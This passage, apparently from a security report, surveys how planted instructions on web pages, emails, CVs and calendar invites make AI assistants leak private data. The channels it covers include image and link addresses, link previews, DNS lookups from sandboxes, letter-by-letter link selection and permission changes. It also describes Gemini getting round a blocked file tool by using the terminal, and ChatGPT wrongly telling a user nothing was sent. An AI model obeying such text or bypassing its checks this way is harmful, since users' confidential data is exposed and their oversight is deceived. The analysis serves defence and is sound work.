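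A model that can execute code can use it to get around restrictions the provider has placed on its other tools. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025) describes such an attack on Google's code editor Antigravity, in which Gemini works as an agent. The user asks Gemini to help connect an application to an Oracle product and gives it the address of an online guide. Halfway down, the guide contains instructions in one-point type for using a tool that supposedly helps the user understand the code. The tool does not exist, but the instructions require Gemini to supply code samples and the user's cloud credentials to use it.

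Antigravity's default settings blocked Gemini's file-reading tool from opening the file that held the credentials, so Gemini printed the file with a terminal command. It then ran a short program to put the credentials and code into a web address, and started a browser agent to open that address. Antigravity restricts the browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

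PromptArmor used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask the user for a review. The attack also needed the browser feature switched on, but PromptArmor found three other ways to extract data that did not. PromptArmor sells security monitoring and gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. Google already warned new users about data theft. According to Willison, Google listed the problem as a known issue it was working to fix.

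### Typical combinations of features

The ratings in this table are judgements, not measured rates, of how easily private data could leak if planted text reached the model and the model followed its instructions.

| Feature set | Who can write to the model | What planted text can reach | Exits | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only files that the user wrote | Nobody else | Nothing, as there is no planted text | Links and images in answers | Very low |
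| Only public web pages | Site owners and people who post on their sites | The user's questions | Links and images in answers | Low |
| Private files and chosen pages, with plain-text answers | Site owners and people who post on their sites | All the sources in use | None | Low, but answers may be slanted |
| Private files and chosen pages, with links or images in answers | Site owners and people who post on their sites | All the sources in use | The user's browser | Medium |
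| Shared notebook with links or images in answers | Anyone whose page a member adds | Every member's sources | Any member's browser | Medium to high |
| Chat with memory and page fetching | Anyone whose page the assistant opens, now or in an earlier chat | The conversation and saved facts | Requests for pages | Medium |
| Private files and automatic source discovery | Anyone whose page ranks well in a search | All the sources in use | Search and page requests | High |
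| Web access and connectors | Also anyone who can send the user mail or a ticket | Connected accounts | Page requests, and messages if the connector can send them | High |
| Agent with files, code execution and internet access | Anyone whose page, file or software package it reads | Everything the agent can open | Any site that the provider has not blocked | Very high |

### The odds for an ordinary notebook

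The odds that an ordinary notebook suffers an attack follow from a simple calculation. Suppose that a share *p* of web pages is malicious and that a malicious page succeeds with probability *q*. Any one page then causes a successful attack with probability *pq*. If a notebook contains *n* pages, and each is an independent draw from the web, the probability of at least one successful attack is

P = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

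As an illustration only, let *p* be 0.1% and *q* be 2%. The chance P of a successful attack on a notebook is then 0.002% with one page, about 0.1% with 50 pages, and about 0.6% if the user lets a research tool import 300 pages. When the probabilities are this small, P is almost exactly *n* × *p* × *q*, so doubling the number of pages doubles the risk. A single user might accept odds of one in a thousand, but a provider with a million 50-page notebooks could expect about a thousand successful attacks.

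### How many pages carry an attack

No published study measures *p* for the pages that people give to their assistants. The best substitute comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They reviewed the matches by hand because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Of 1.2 billion addresses, 9,676 had genuine planted instructions, or about one in 124,000.

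Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions in the study were meant to extract confidential information. Nine targeted the assistant's own instructions and four targeted secrets. The 13 appeared on ten pages, which would be fewer than one page in 100 million even if all ten were in the Common Crawl sample.

These figures give much lower odds. If *q* stays at 2% and the notebook has 50 pages, the assistant would follow some planted instruction, usually a harmless one, in about eight notebooks in a million. It would follow an instruction aimed at theft in fewer than one in 100 million.

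These figures are lower bounds. The search could find only wording that resembled known attacks, so it would miss most persuasive attacks, as well as instructions in other languages or in images. Common Crawl also lacks pages behind a login, and a site that recognises AI fetchers can send Common Crawl's crawler a page without the attack.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for popular attack phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match fitted the page around it, and had people check the results. The scan left out most social media. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, few of them sophisticated. Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At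 that pace it would triple within a year, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a handful of pages or from thousands.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten cases that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by looking for four common phrases. One gives an AI agent step-by-step instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, and another tells it to delete files. Only one asks for a secret key, and it may be part of a hacking contest puzzle, because it also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in such contests.

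Five of the ten examples were in code comments or metadata, which an assistant that imports only visible text should never receive. Forcepoint searched specifically for such pages and does not say how many it checked, so the examples show what attackers try but can't be used to estimate *p*.

Sewani suspects organised tooling because the same templates appear on several sites. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known trick would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

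### Why targeted attacks break the calculation

Estimates of *q* vary even more than estimates of *p*, because *q* depends on how much work the attacker has done. In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, closed commercial models followed the planted instructions in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. Those instructions were found on real web pages, and most were crude. The tailored email that OpenAI described succeeded half the time against ChatGPT's research tool in 2025.

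Newer models can do far better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios against its coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in a mode that automatically screens the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions ask the agent to install a malicious software package.

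The formula treats a notebook's pages as independent draws from the whole web, but even ordinary planted text is clustered by site. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found belonged to only 285 sites. If someone imports 20 pages from one site, there will probably be planted text in all of them or in none.

The assumption fails completely when an attacker chooses a page that the victim is going to add. The purchasing manager will certainly want her supplier's delivery terms. If the supplier is hostile, or somebody has altered its website, *p* for that page is 1, however safe the rest of the web is. Her risk is then *q*, even if she keeps the notebook small. At the illustrative 2%, that is 20 times the risk from 50 random pages, and with an attack as effective as the one OpenAI described it would be 50%.

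The attacker can also test a page before publishing it, using the same product as the victim, which raises *q*. If a page works against one person's assistant, it is likely to work against everyone else who adds it while the provider runs the same model. The thousand successful attacks in the illustration might therefore be spread unevenly over the year, perhaps with none for months and then many in one afternoon.

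The risk also grows with repeated use. The manager asks her notebook many questions, and the supplier's page may be in the context each time. If the attack had an independent 2% chance of succeeding with each answer, the chance of it succeeding at least once in 30 questions would be about 45%. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that detects an attack once will usually detect it again.

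## How private data leaves the product

Private data usually leaves an assistant inside a web address, because most servers log the whole address of every request. An attacker who runs a server can therefore read a contract price, for example, from the end of an image address, even if the image does not exist.

The planted text contains instructions for the model to write a specific web address and add specific private details to it. Other software then requests that address. The routes out of the product differ in which software makes the request and whether the user has to do anything.

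| Exit | What triggers the request | Must the user click? | What reaches the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser or app displays the answer | No | The data in the address, plus the user's internet address, browser type and time of viewing |
| Link in an answer | The user opens the link | Yes | The same as for an image |
| Link preview | A messaging app fetches details of the linked page | No | The data in the address |
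| Image added to a document or email | The user's browser or mail program displays it | No | The same as for an image in an answer |
| Text added to a shared item | No request, because the attacker opens the item | No | Whatever the assistant wrote there |
| Name lookup from a code sandbox | Code that the model runs | No | Fragments of data inside the names |
| False alert in an answer | The user believes the alert | Yes, or scans a code | Whatever the user types on the attacker's page |

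An assistant that opens pages can also leak private data by requesting a web address that contains it. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini leaked users' saved information and location this way even after Google restricted images and links. When the request comes from the provider's servers, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT, it may leave no trace in the user's browser or their employer's monitoring, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

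### Images in answers

Assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with ordinary punctuation. If an answer includes an image, the browser requests it immediately, and the user may notice only a broken picture. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) calls this one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models. Rehberger found and reported it in 11 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat.

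Google's notebook had the same flaw when it was still called NotebookLM. *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, begins with a customer who controls only their own profile. If a company exports its customer list and an employee opens it in NotebookLM, whatever that customer wrote in the profile enters the model's context.

In the demonstration, the description field for a customer called Sarah contained instructions. When the user asked NotebookLM to show the customers, it printed a message that the injection had succeeded. When the user asked about Sarah, the answer included an image whose address contained the email address and code from the row above hers. When the browser requested the image, it sent both to Rehberger's server.

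Rehberger then added a second document containing internal sales information. Instructions in one row of the customer list made the model copy the US and German sales figures from that document into the image address.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but had not fixed it 132 days later, when Rehberger published the post. Google's team then contacted Rehberger, and by 19 April 2024 it had closed the leak through images. The attack had worked consistently at the time of the report and less reliably just before publication, though the post gives no counts. Rehberger had advised Google to stop showing both images and clickable links that point to arbitrary sites. The post confirms a fix only for images, and a link inviting the user to sign in again could send out the same figures with one click.

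Providers also have to block a leak in every version of a product. OpenAI had introduced a check on image addresses in ChatGPT by December 2023, but the mobile apps lacked it, and so did the macOS app released in 2024. Rehberger combined this gap with ChatGPT's memory. Hostile text on a website or in a document could make ChatGPT save an instruction to send out the user's later conversations as well.

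### Content security policy

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. The rules list the domains from which the browser may load each kind of content, such as images or scripts. If an answer contains an image from any other domain, the browser does not request it, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The browser enforces the policy regardless of what the model writes, so planted text cannot turn it off.

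The policy still fails if the attacker finds one address on a permitted domain that stores what it receives or passes it on, and large domains often host other people's content. In 2023 Google gave Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini, access to users' personal documents. Willison writes in *Hacking Google Bard* that Bard's policy limited images to Google's own domains. But anyone can run a small program on Google's Apps Script service, which uses a Google domain. Researchers shared with the victim a Google Doc that contained instructions, and Bard put data from the conversation into an image address that led to their program.

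Superhuman, a mail application, made a similar mistake. Its policy allowed images from the domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. A form accepts answers written into its address, so a browser that tries to load the form as an image submits those answers. PromptArmor planted instructions in an email, telling the assistant that the user must be able to give feedback on her search results and that the feedback form needed filling in. When the user asked for a summary of her recent mail, the assistant put text from other messages into the form's address and displayed that address as an image. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the attack took content from dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman fixed the flaw. In April, PromptArmor reported an attack on OpenAI's Codex that used Google Forms in the same way, which OpenAI has since fixed.

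A domain can also change hands. Agentforce, a product from the customer-management software company Salesforce, lets employees question an AI agent about their sales records, some of which come from a web form that anyone can fill in. In an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security put instructions into the form. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent collected other potential customers' email addresses and wrote them into the web address of an image.

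Salesforce's policy should have blocked the image, but its list of trusted domains still included one that the company had allowed to expire. The domain was for sale for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The researchers registered it and used it to receive the data. Salesforce corrected the list and, as Willison notes, added a separate mechanism that stops its agents from writing links to untrusted domains.

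In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that had to get past three defences. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts. It began with an email that read like an ordinary request to its human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. Copilot then put the most sensitive details it found into a web address.

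Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in one alternative Markdown notation. The researchers used that notation for an image, because a browser loads images without a click. The content security policy then blocked the image, since the attacker's domain was not on its list of allowed domains, but the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that creates previews by fetching whatever address it receives. The researchers put the attacker's address inside an address for the Teams service. The employee's browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

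The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and reported no known exploitation against customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind to need no click. That seems too generous, because the NotebookLM image loaded without a click in 2023.

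Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict policy would have stopped the leak. Such a policy blocks everything by default and lists only the addresses the application needs, without wildcards, which approve every address under a domain. They ran no experiments, but the EchoLeak chain supports their view, since the policy did block the attacker's own domain. A provider should therefore check whether a stranger could read data sent to each permitted domain, including domains the provider owns, since Microsoft owned the Teams service used in the leak.

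GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, looks similar to the victim but did not need a trusted domain. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains how Noma's researchers planted instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee ran a related search, Gemini also searched the company's mail, calendars and documents for what the attacker wanted, then wrote the results into an image address on the attacker's domain.

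TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* quotes Sasi Levi of Noma as saying that Google "didn't filter HTML output", meaning the formatting code in the answer. Noma reported the problem in June 2025, and Google had resolved it by November without publishing the technical details. A policy that limited images to Google's domains would have blocked this request. However, the Bard attack suggests that a determined attacker would then have looked for a Google address that passes data on.

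Lists of permitted domains have the same weakness outside the browser. By default, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with a user's files, can connect only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. As Willison describes, PromptArmor's attack gave the agent the attacker's key to that service and had it upload the user's files. The files went to Anthropic's servers, as the rules allowed, but into the attacker's account.

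### Links and previews

A content security policy governs what the page loads, but it does not normally stop the user from opening a link, which sends the same kind of address to the same kind of server. The user may notice something wrong before clicking, but the attacker can make that difficult. In February 2024 researchers found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a phishing email. Copilot searched the user's inbox, then put what it found into a link using characters that screens do not show, so even a careful user would not have seen her own data in it. Rehberger records that Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon took a blunter approach with Q, its business assistant, and stopped displaying clickable links.

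Google chose a confirmation page for Colab, its tool for writing and running code in a browser. Every link in an answer goes through a Google address that can show this page before the user leaves. Embrace The Red found that the page appeared only for sites outside Google, so links to Apps Script programs opened directly, the same gap that Bard's list of permitted domains had left. In the demonstration, planted text made Gemini ask the user for personal information and put it, along with source code, into a link to such a program.

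In messaging apps, data can leak without the user clicking a link. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app fetches the linked page to show its title and a thumbnail. If an AI agent posts the link, that fetch sends the site any private data the agent has put in the address.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows this with OpenClaw, an agent that people use through their usual messaging apps. OpenClaw was exposed in its default configuration with Telegram. PromptArmor set up a site that logs preview requests, and the logs showed a name and a secret key in a requested address. The logs also identified the program that made each request, such as Slack's or Telegram's preview bot. An agent's developer may therefore check every way data can leave its own software and still miss one in the app that displays the messages. OpenClaw users can switch off Telegram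 previews with one setting, which stops the data from reaching the test site.

### Edits to documents, messages and permissions

Assistants that can edit documents can put images in pages as well as in answers. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV and asks Notion's assistant to update the notes in a hiring tracker. The CV contains instructions in tiny white text, covered by a white rectangle. The assistant follows them, gathers all the text in the tracker, adds it to a web address and inserts an image with that address into the page.

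Notion then asked the user whether she trusted the outside site. It had already saved the edit, her browser had requested the image, and the attacker's server had logged salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals, so refusing made no difference. Notion changed this on 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published its account. A confirmation prompt protects data only if the software waits for the answer before it does anything, including displaying a preview of the change.

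PromptArmor did not try to defeat the scan that Notion runs on uploaded files, because it was testing how data could leave the product and the instructions could have come from a web page instead. It advised Notion to adopt a strong content security policy and to prevent Notion's image-delivery service from forwarding requests to other sites. The Teams service bypassed Microsoft's policy by forwarding requests in this way.

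Sending something only to the user can be risky for the same reason. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening an email would make the request. Willison explains that the attack, published in May 2026, could also leak download links that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, creates in advance. These links need no further sign-in, so an attacker who received one could fetch the whole file.

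An assistant can leak data through an edit, without sending a request to a server the attacker owns. Researchers at Miggo Security sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, according to Dataconomy (2026). When the victim asked Gemini about her schedule, Gemini read all the relevant events, including the hostile one, and wrote private calendar data into the description of a new event that the attacker could read. The data never left Google's systems, so neither a content security policy nor a filter on links would have caught it. According to the security company Praetorian, data could leak through any field, log or file an assistant can write to (The Hacker News, 2026).

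An attacker can also expose private data by changing permissions, without copying any text. Rehberger describes this attack on Chat with Code, a former ChatGPT plugin. If the user had ChatGPT visit a hostile website, the page could make the plugin switch private code repositories on GitHub to public, so that anyone, including the attacker, could read them.

### Name lookups from a code sandbox

ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. But the sandbox could still look up domain names. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to get the site's numerical address from the domain name system (DNS). The lookup passes from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server and see every name looked up, including any invented text in front of the domain.

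Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used domain-name lookups to send private data out of the sandbox. Code in the sandbox split the data into fragments, put each one into a name under the attacker's domain, and looked the names up. The attacker's server collected the lookups and reassembled the text. The sandbox would have blocked an ordinary connection to a website, but this method didn't need one. Replies to the lookups could carry commands, so the researchers could also control the sandbox remotely.

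The attack started when a user pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps one advertised online as a productivity trick, or used a customised version of ChatGPT whose builder had included the malicious instructions. Every later message in the conversation could then leak. Providers train models to trust instructions from users and builders more than web pages, and Check Point did not test whether a hostile page could trigger the attack.

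In one demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT a PDF of laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally shows a warning or asks for approval when a customised version sends data to an outside service, but it did neither here. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer.

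OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before the report came out. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

Lookups carry only a little text at a time, and a web address can't hold a long document. According to The Decoder, this limited a 2025 attack in which a hidden prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive. The attack could send out small amounts of data but not entire documents. That limit offers only modest protection, because the attackers wanted API keys, short codes that give software access to an account, and a key fits easily into an address. The model can also read the documents itself and send only its conclusions, as the medical demonstration shows. For the purchasing manager, a one-line summary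 of the lowest price she would accept could be worth more to the supplier than all three drafts.

### When the user is the exit

Even if a provider blocks every automatic request, an attacker can still use the assistant to persuade the user to hand over data. *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026 by the security company Permiso, describes a test that used a Firefox feature for sending a page to ChatGPT and asking for a summary. The researchers added instructions to the README of a software project. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary of the page, then a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. They got the same result with an ordinary web page they had written.

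Permiso calls the problem a transfer of trust. The warning came from a stranger's page, but it appeared in ChatGPT's usual format, with no sign of where the link had come from. Someone who would ignore such a warning in an email may believe it when it appears below a summary she asked for. Neither the link nor the warning contains any of her data, and the theft happens later, if she opens the link and types her password.

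In another version, the answer displayed a QR code containing a web address. On a computer, a user can hover over a link to see where it leads, and a password manager may refuse to fill in a password on an unfamiliar site. Scanning the code with a phone bypasses these checks and any filters the user's employer runs on the computer.

A third test used an image to track readers. The image had a fixed address, so it carried no text from the conversation, but each time ChatGPT displayed the answer, the attacker's server recorded the reader's IP address, browser type, the time and, in some cases, the page that requested the image. These records could confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT, which would help an attacker prepare a more convincing message. Permiso did not show private documents leaving by this route and reports no success rates.

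These attacks work even when the assistant has no private data, which is why they do not fit the lethal trifecta. A chat that contains only a public web page can display a false alert that prompts the user to enter a secret. So separating contracts from suppliers' pages would not protect the manager against a fake request to sign in to her notebook again.

Phishing text can also enter through logs. Programs that run on a company's cloud account log each visit, including the label the visitor's browser sends to identify itself, which the visitor can set to any text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, Tenable's researchers put instructions in that label and then had Gemini explain the logs, as an administrator might. Gemini included their phishing link in its summary. The attacker needed no account with the company, and the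 person reading the summary was likely to have access to the company's most sensitive systems.

An attacker can use the false text to get a user's approval instead of a password. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw called WebPromptTrap in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. A legitimate-looking article contained hidden instructions, and the browser's summary of it led users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0. A product that asks for permission before sending data out depends on the user's judgement, and in this attack the user was relying on a summary the attacker had influenced.

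## Rules on which addresses an assistant may open

Opening a web page sends its address to the site's owner, including any private data the model has added to the address. Providers can't control what other people's servers record, so they restrict which addresses their own software will request. Some limit the sites an address may lead to, while others use a URL provenance rule, which allows or blocks an address based on where the assistant got it.

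### Why software has to enforce the rule

A provider could instruct the model never to send private data to strangers. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares such instructions with checks that run outside the model. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and always asked it to summarise a page. Their software fetched the page and put its text in the model's context beside a made-up API key. The page contained instructions to send that key to a server the researchers ran.

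The instructions were in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, which are server replies that forward a visitor to another address. The instructions were for the agent to send the key either whole or in four pieces, one per request. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, and in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) a request reached the attacker's server. No request reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary that the user would have seen looked normal, so a filter on the assistant's answers would have missed them.

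Splitting the key helps an attacker get past filters that look for a complete secret, since a four-character piece resembles ordinary tracking data. It also makes the attack less reliable. At least one request arrived in 99% of the runs with a single request and in 77% of the runs with four, and the 77% doesn't measure how often all four pieces arrived. The study also measures how much the first requests reveal, but this measure is unreliable. For split keys, the figure is lower for the first three requests than for the first alone, which is impossible under the study's own definition.

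The researchers then tested each defence 30 times against the simplest attack, with instructions in the body of the page and the key in one request.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | A request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
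| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains worked even though the agent tried to send the key every time, because the software enforced it without relying on the model. This is the study's most useful result, although the list was bound to succeed because the researchers deliberately chose an attacking domain that was not among its four entries. The filter for suspicious addresses had a similar advantage, since it blocked addresses containing "collect" and the attack addresses contained that word.

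The last two rows are harder to interpret. A filter that checks an address after the model has written it should not change whether the model tries to leak the key, so the low figures may reflect how the study counted attempts. The model was also small and old, and the researchers placed the key where it was easy to find. Rall and colleagues found that several commercial models resisted similar attacks. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often current assistants leak data, but good evidence that a check outside the model still works when the model has been deceived.

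### Lists of trusted sites

A list of trusted sites guarantees only that the assistant's first request goes to a site on the list. The list also applies to addresses the user types, so if the manager's supplier is not on it, the assistant won't open the supplier's page even when she asks. This is a serious limitation for a product meant to read any page. OpenAI argues in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and that people who see many false alarms learn to click through them.

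Allowing only trusted sites is also a weak safeguard, because a trusted site may forward the request to another one. Tenable (2025) found that ChatGPT checked most links and images before displaying them and always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing uses such addresses for its search results, and each one forwards the visitor to the site it lists. Anyone whose page appeared in Bing therefore had a trusted address that led to it, which Tenable calls "an open redirect as a service".

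Bing's addresses are fixed, so ChatGPT could not add private data to them. Tenable's researchers got round this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. Their *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that planted text could then make ChatGPT display the links for H, E, L, L and O in turn. The sequence of requests revealed the word "Hello", even though no address contained it. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found.

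Anthropic lets developers choose which domains Claude can fetch pages from. Willison (2025) considers this much stronger than Anthropic's default rule, provided the listed domains "absolutely cannot be used for exfiltrating data", but says such domains are tricky to find. For example, the attacks through Google Forms and Microsoft Teams both used domains that a careful company had approved.

### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

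After Radware's ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it received it, with nothing changed or added. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, got past this rule with the same idea that Tenable used against the trusted list.

Babo sent the victim an email containing instructions and a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the email, found the private data the instructions described, and opened the matching addresses one character at a time. Babo added a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so that the attacker could put the characters in the right order. Ten positions need 360 addresses for letters and digits. Radware recorded a 100% success rate for an upgraded version but did not state how many attempts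 it made.

OpenAI also had a rule that stopped ChatGPT from opening addresses an attacker had stored in its memory. Babo got around this rule too, using a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT. The file made ChatGPT remember to read a particular email before answering each message. The email contained the addresses, so the rule allowed ChatGPT to open them, and the leak continued in later conversations. The rule restricted addresses by where they came from and did not cover the stored instruction to read the email.

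Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, but Radware does not describe the fix. The details became public on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Later that month OpenAI explained its current rule. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public pages by following links. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. If it has, ChatGPT opens the page. Otherwise, the software either has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

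An address that someone published independently of the manager's conversation is very unlikely to contain her contract price. OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". OpenAI does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of planted instructions.

Letting an assistant open only addresses that a crawler has already found blocks fewer useful pages than a list of trusted sites, because an obscure supplier's public page passes as easily as a newspaper's. But the rule can also block harmless pages that the crawler has not reached, such as one published that morning or a quotation at a private address. The rule does not apply to an address that the user types. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats that address as safe for the rest of the chat.

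In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement but objects that an attacker can still leak data by having the assistant open one page per letter, if the crawler has already seen those pages. An ordinary blog probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed for the letters and digits. An attacker could also use thousands of pages and plant text that teaches the model what each one means. According to Rehberger, OpenAI's technical paper on the rule acknowledges the problem. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and will build features without it, as happened with the earlier check in the Mac and iPhone apps.

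### Addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic's rule limits Claude to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so Claude cannot open an address it has composed itself. The rule does not need a crawler. If planted text contains an instruction to add the user's recent answers to an address and open it, the software blocks the request, however persuasive the text is. Willison tested the rule in the Claude app in September 2025 and found that it worked.

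Claude can immediately open any address the user types, even if it is new or unlisted. The restriction affects addresses that Claude would have to work out, such as the next page of a catalogue, where only one number in the address changes.

The guarantee depends on what counts as coming from the user. Willison points out that many applications paste untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into the part of the context reserved for the user's messages. Every link in that email then counts as coming from the user. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a chat creates the same problem.

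Until July 2026, Claude could also open any link on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's memory relied on this. The user asked Claude to compare some coffee shops, and one of the shops' websites belonged to Paul. The site sent the hostile text only to Claude's page fetcher, so a human visitor would have seen nothing suspicious.

Paul's text resembled a security check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated visitors. According to Willison (2026), Paul wrote that AI assistants could now authenticate themselves by giving their user's name. He also mentioned the restriction on Claude's fetching and gave it as the reason Claude would have to browse the site's user profiles letter by letter.

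A link for each letter appeared below the instructions. If the user's name was Anna, Claude opened the link for "a", which led to a page with links for "aa", "ab" and so on, and then opened the link for "an". Paul's server created these pages as Claude requested them. The rule allowed every address because each had appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. Paul could then read the name from the server's log.

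Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped Claude from following links in pages it fetched. Claude can now open only addresses supplied by the user or a search, so it can no longer follow a link from a shop's home page to its menu unless a search also finds the menu.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the attack on a test agent with an API key in its memory. Each page had 37 links, one for each letter, each digit and the hyphen, and the agent took one or two seconds to choose each link. The server's log contained the complete key. The researchers had configured the agent to follow instructions on web pages and to complete verification steps, so the test shows that the method can leak a key but not how often it would work on a commercial assistant. They also describe a variant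 in which the agent infers a fact it was never told, such as the user's home city from the name of a hackathon, and spells it out in the same way.

Paul's attack and ZombieAgent both hid the data in the model's choice of links, but OpenAI's rule would block Paul's attack and might not block ZombieAgent. Paul's server generated addresses during the attack, so the crawler could not have seen them. Paul also could not have published them all in advance, because there are about 95 million billion possible 12-letter names. ZombieAgent needs only 26 pages for each position, or 312 for a 12-letter name, and an attacker could wait for a crawler to find those. Anthropic's repaired rule probably has the same weakness, because a search could return an attacker's 312 pages.

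The repair applies to the Claude app. In the version for developers, Claude could still open links on fetched pages by default in November 2026, according to the Chinese edition of its documentation, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*. A new setting lets developers exclude these links. It also closes another gap, which arises when a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code. Claude can write a program that prints an address containing private data, and the address then counts as one that a tool supplied.

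Anthropic's software also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key, unless the user or the developer supplied it. This check would miss a key sent one character at a time. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) states that filters of this kind look for known secrets and never test whether harmless-looking output carries hidden information.

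Anthropic doesn't present its rule as sufficient. *Web fetch tool*, its English documentation, advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers worried about data theft can limit the number of pages Claude fetches, restrict it to certain domains, or switch the tool off.

### No live requests

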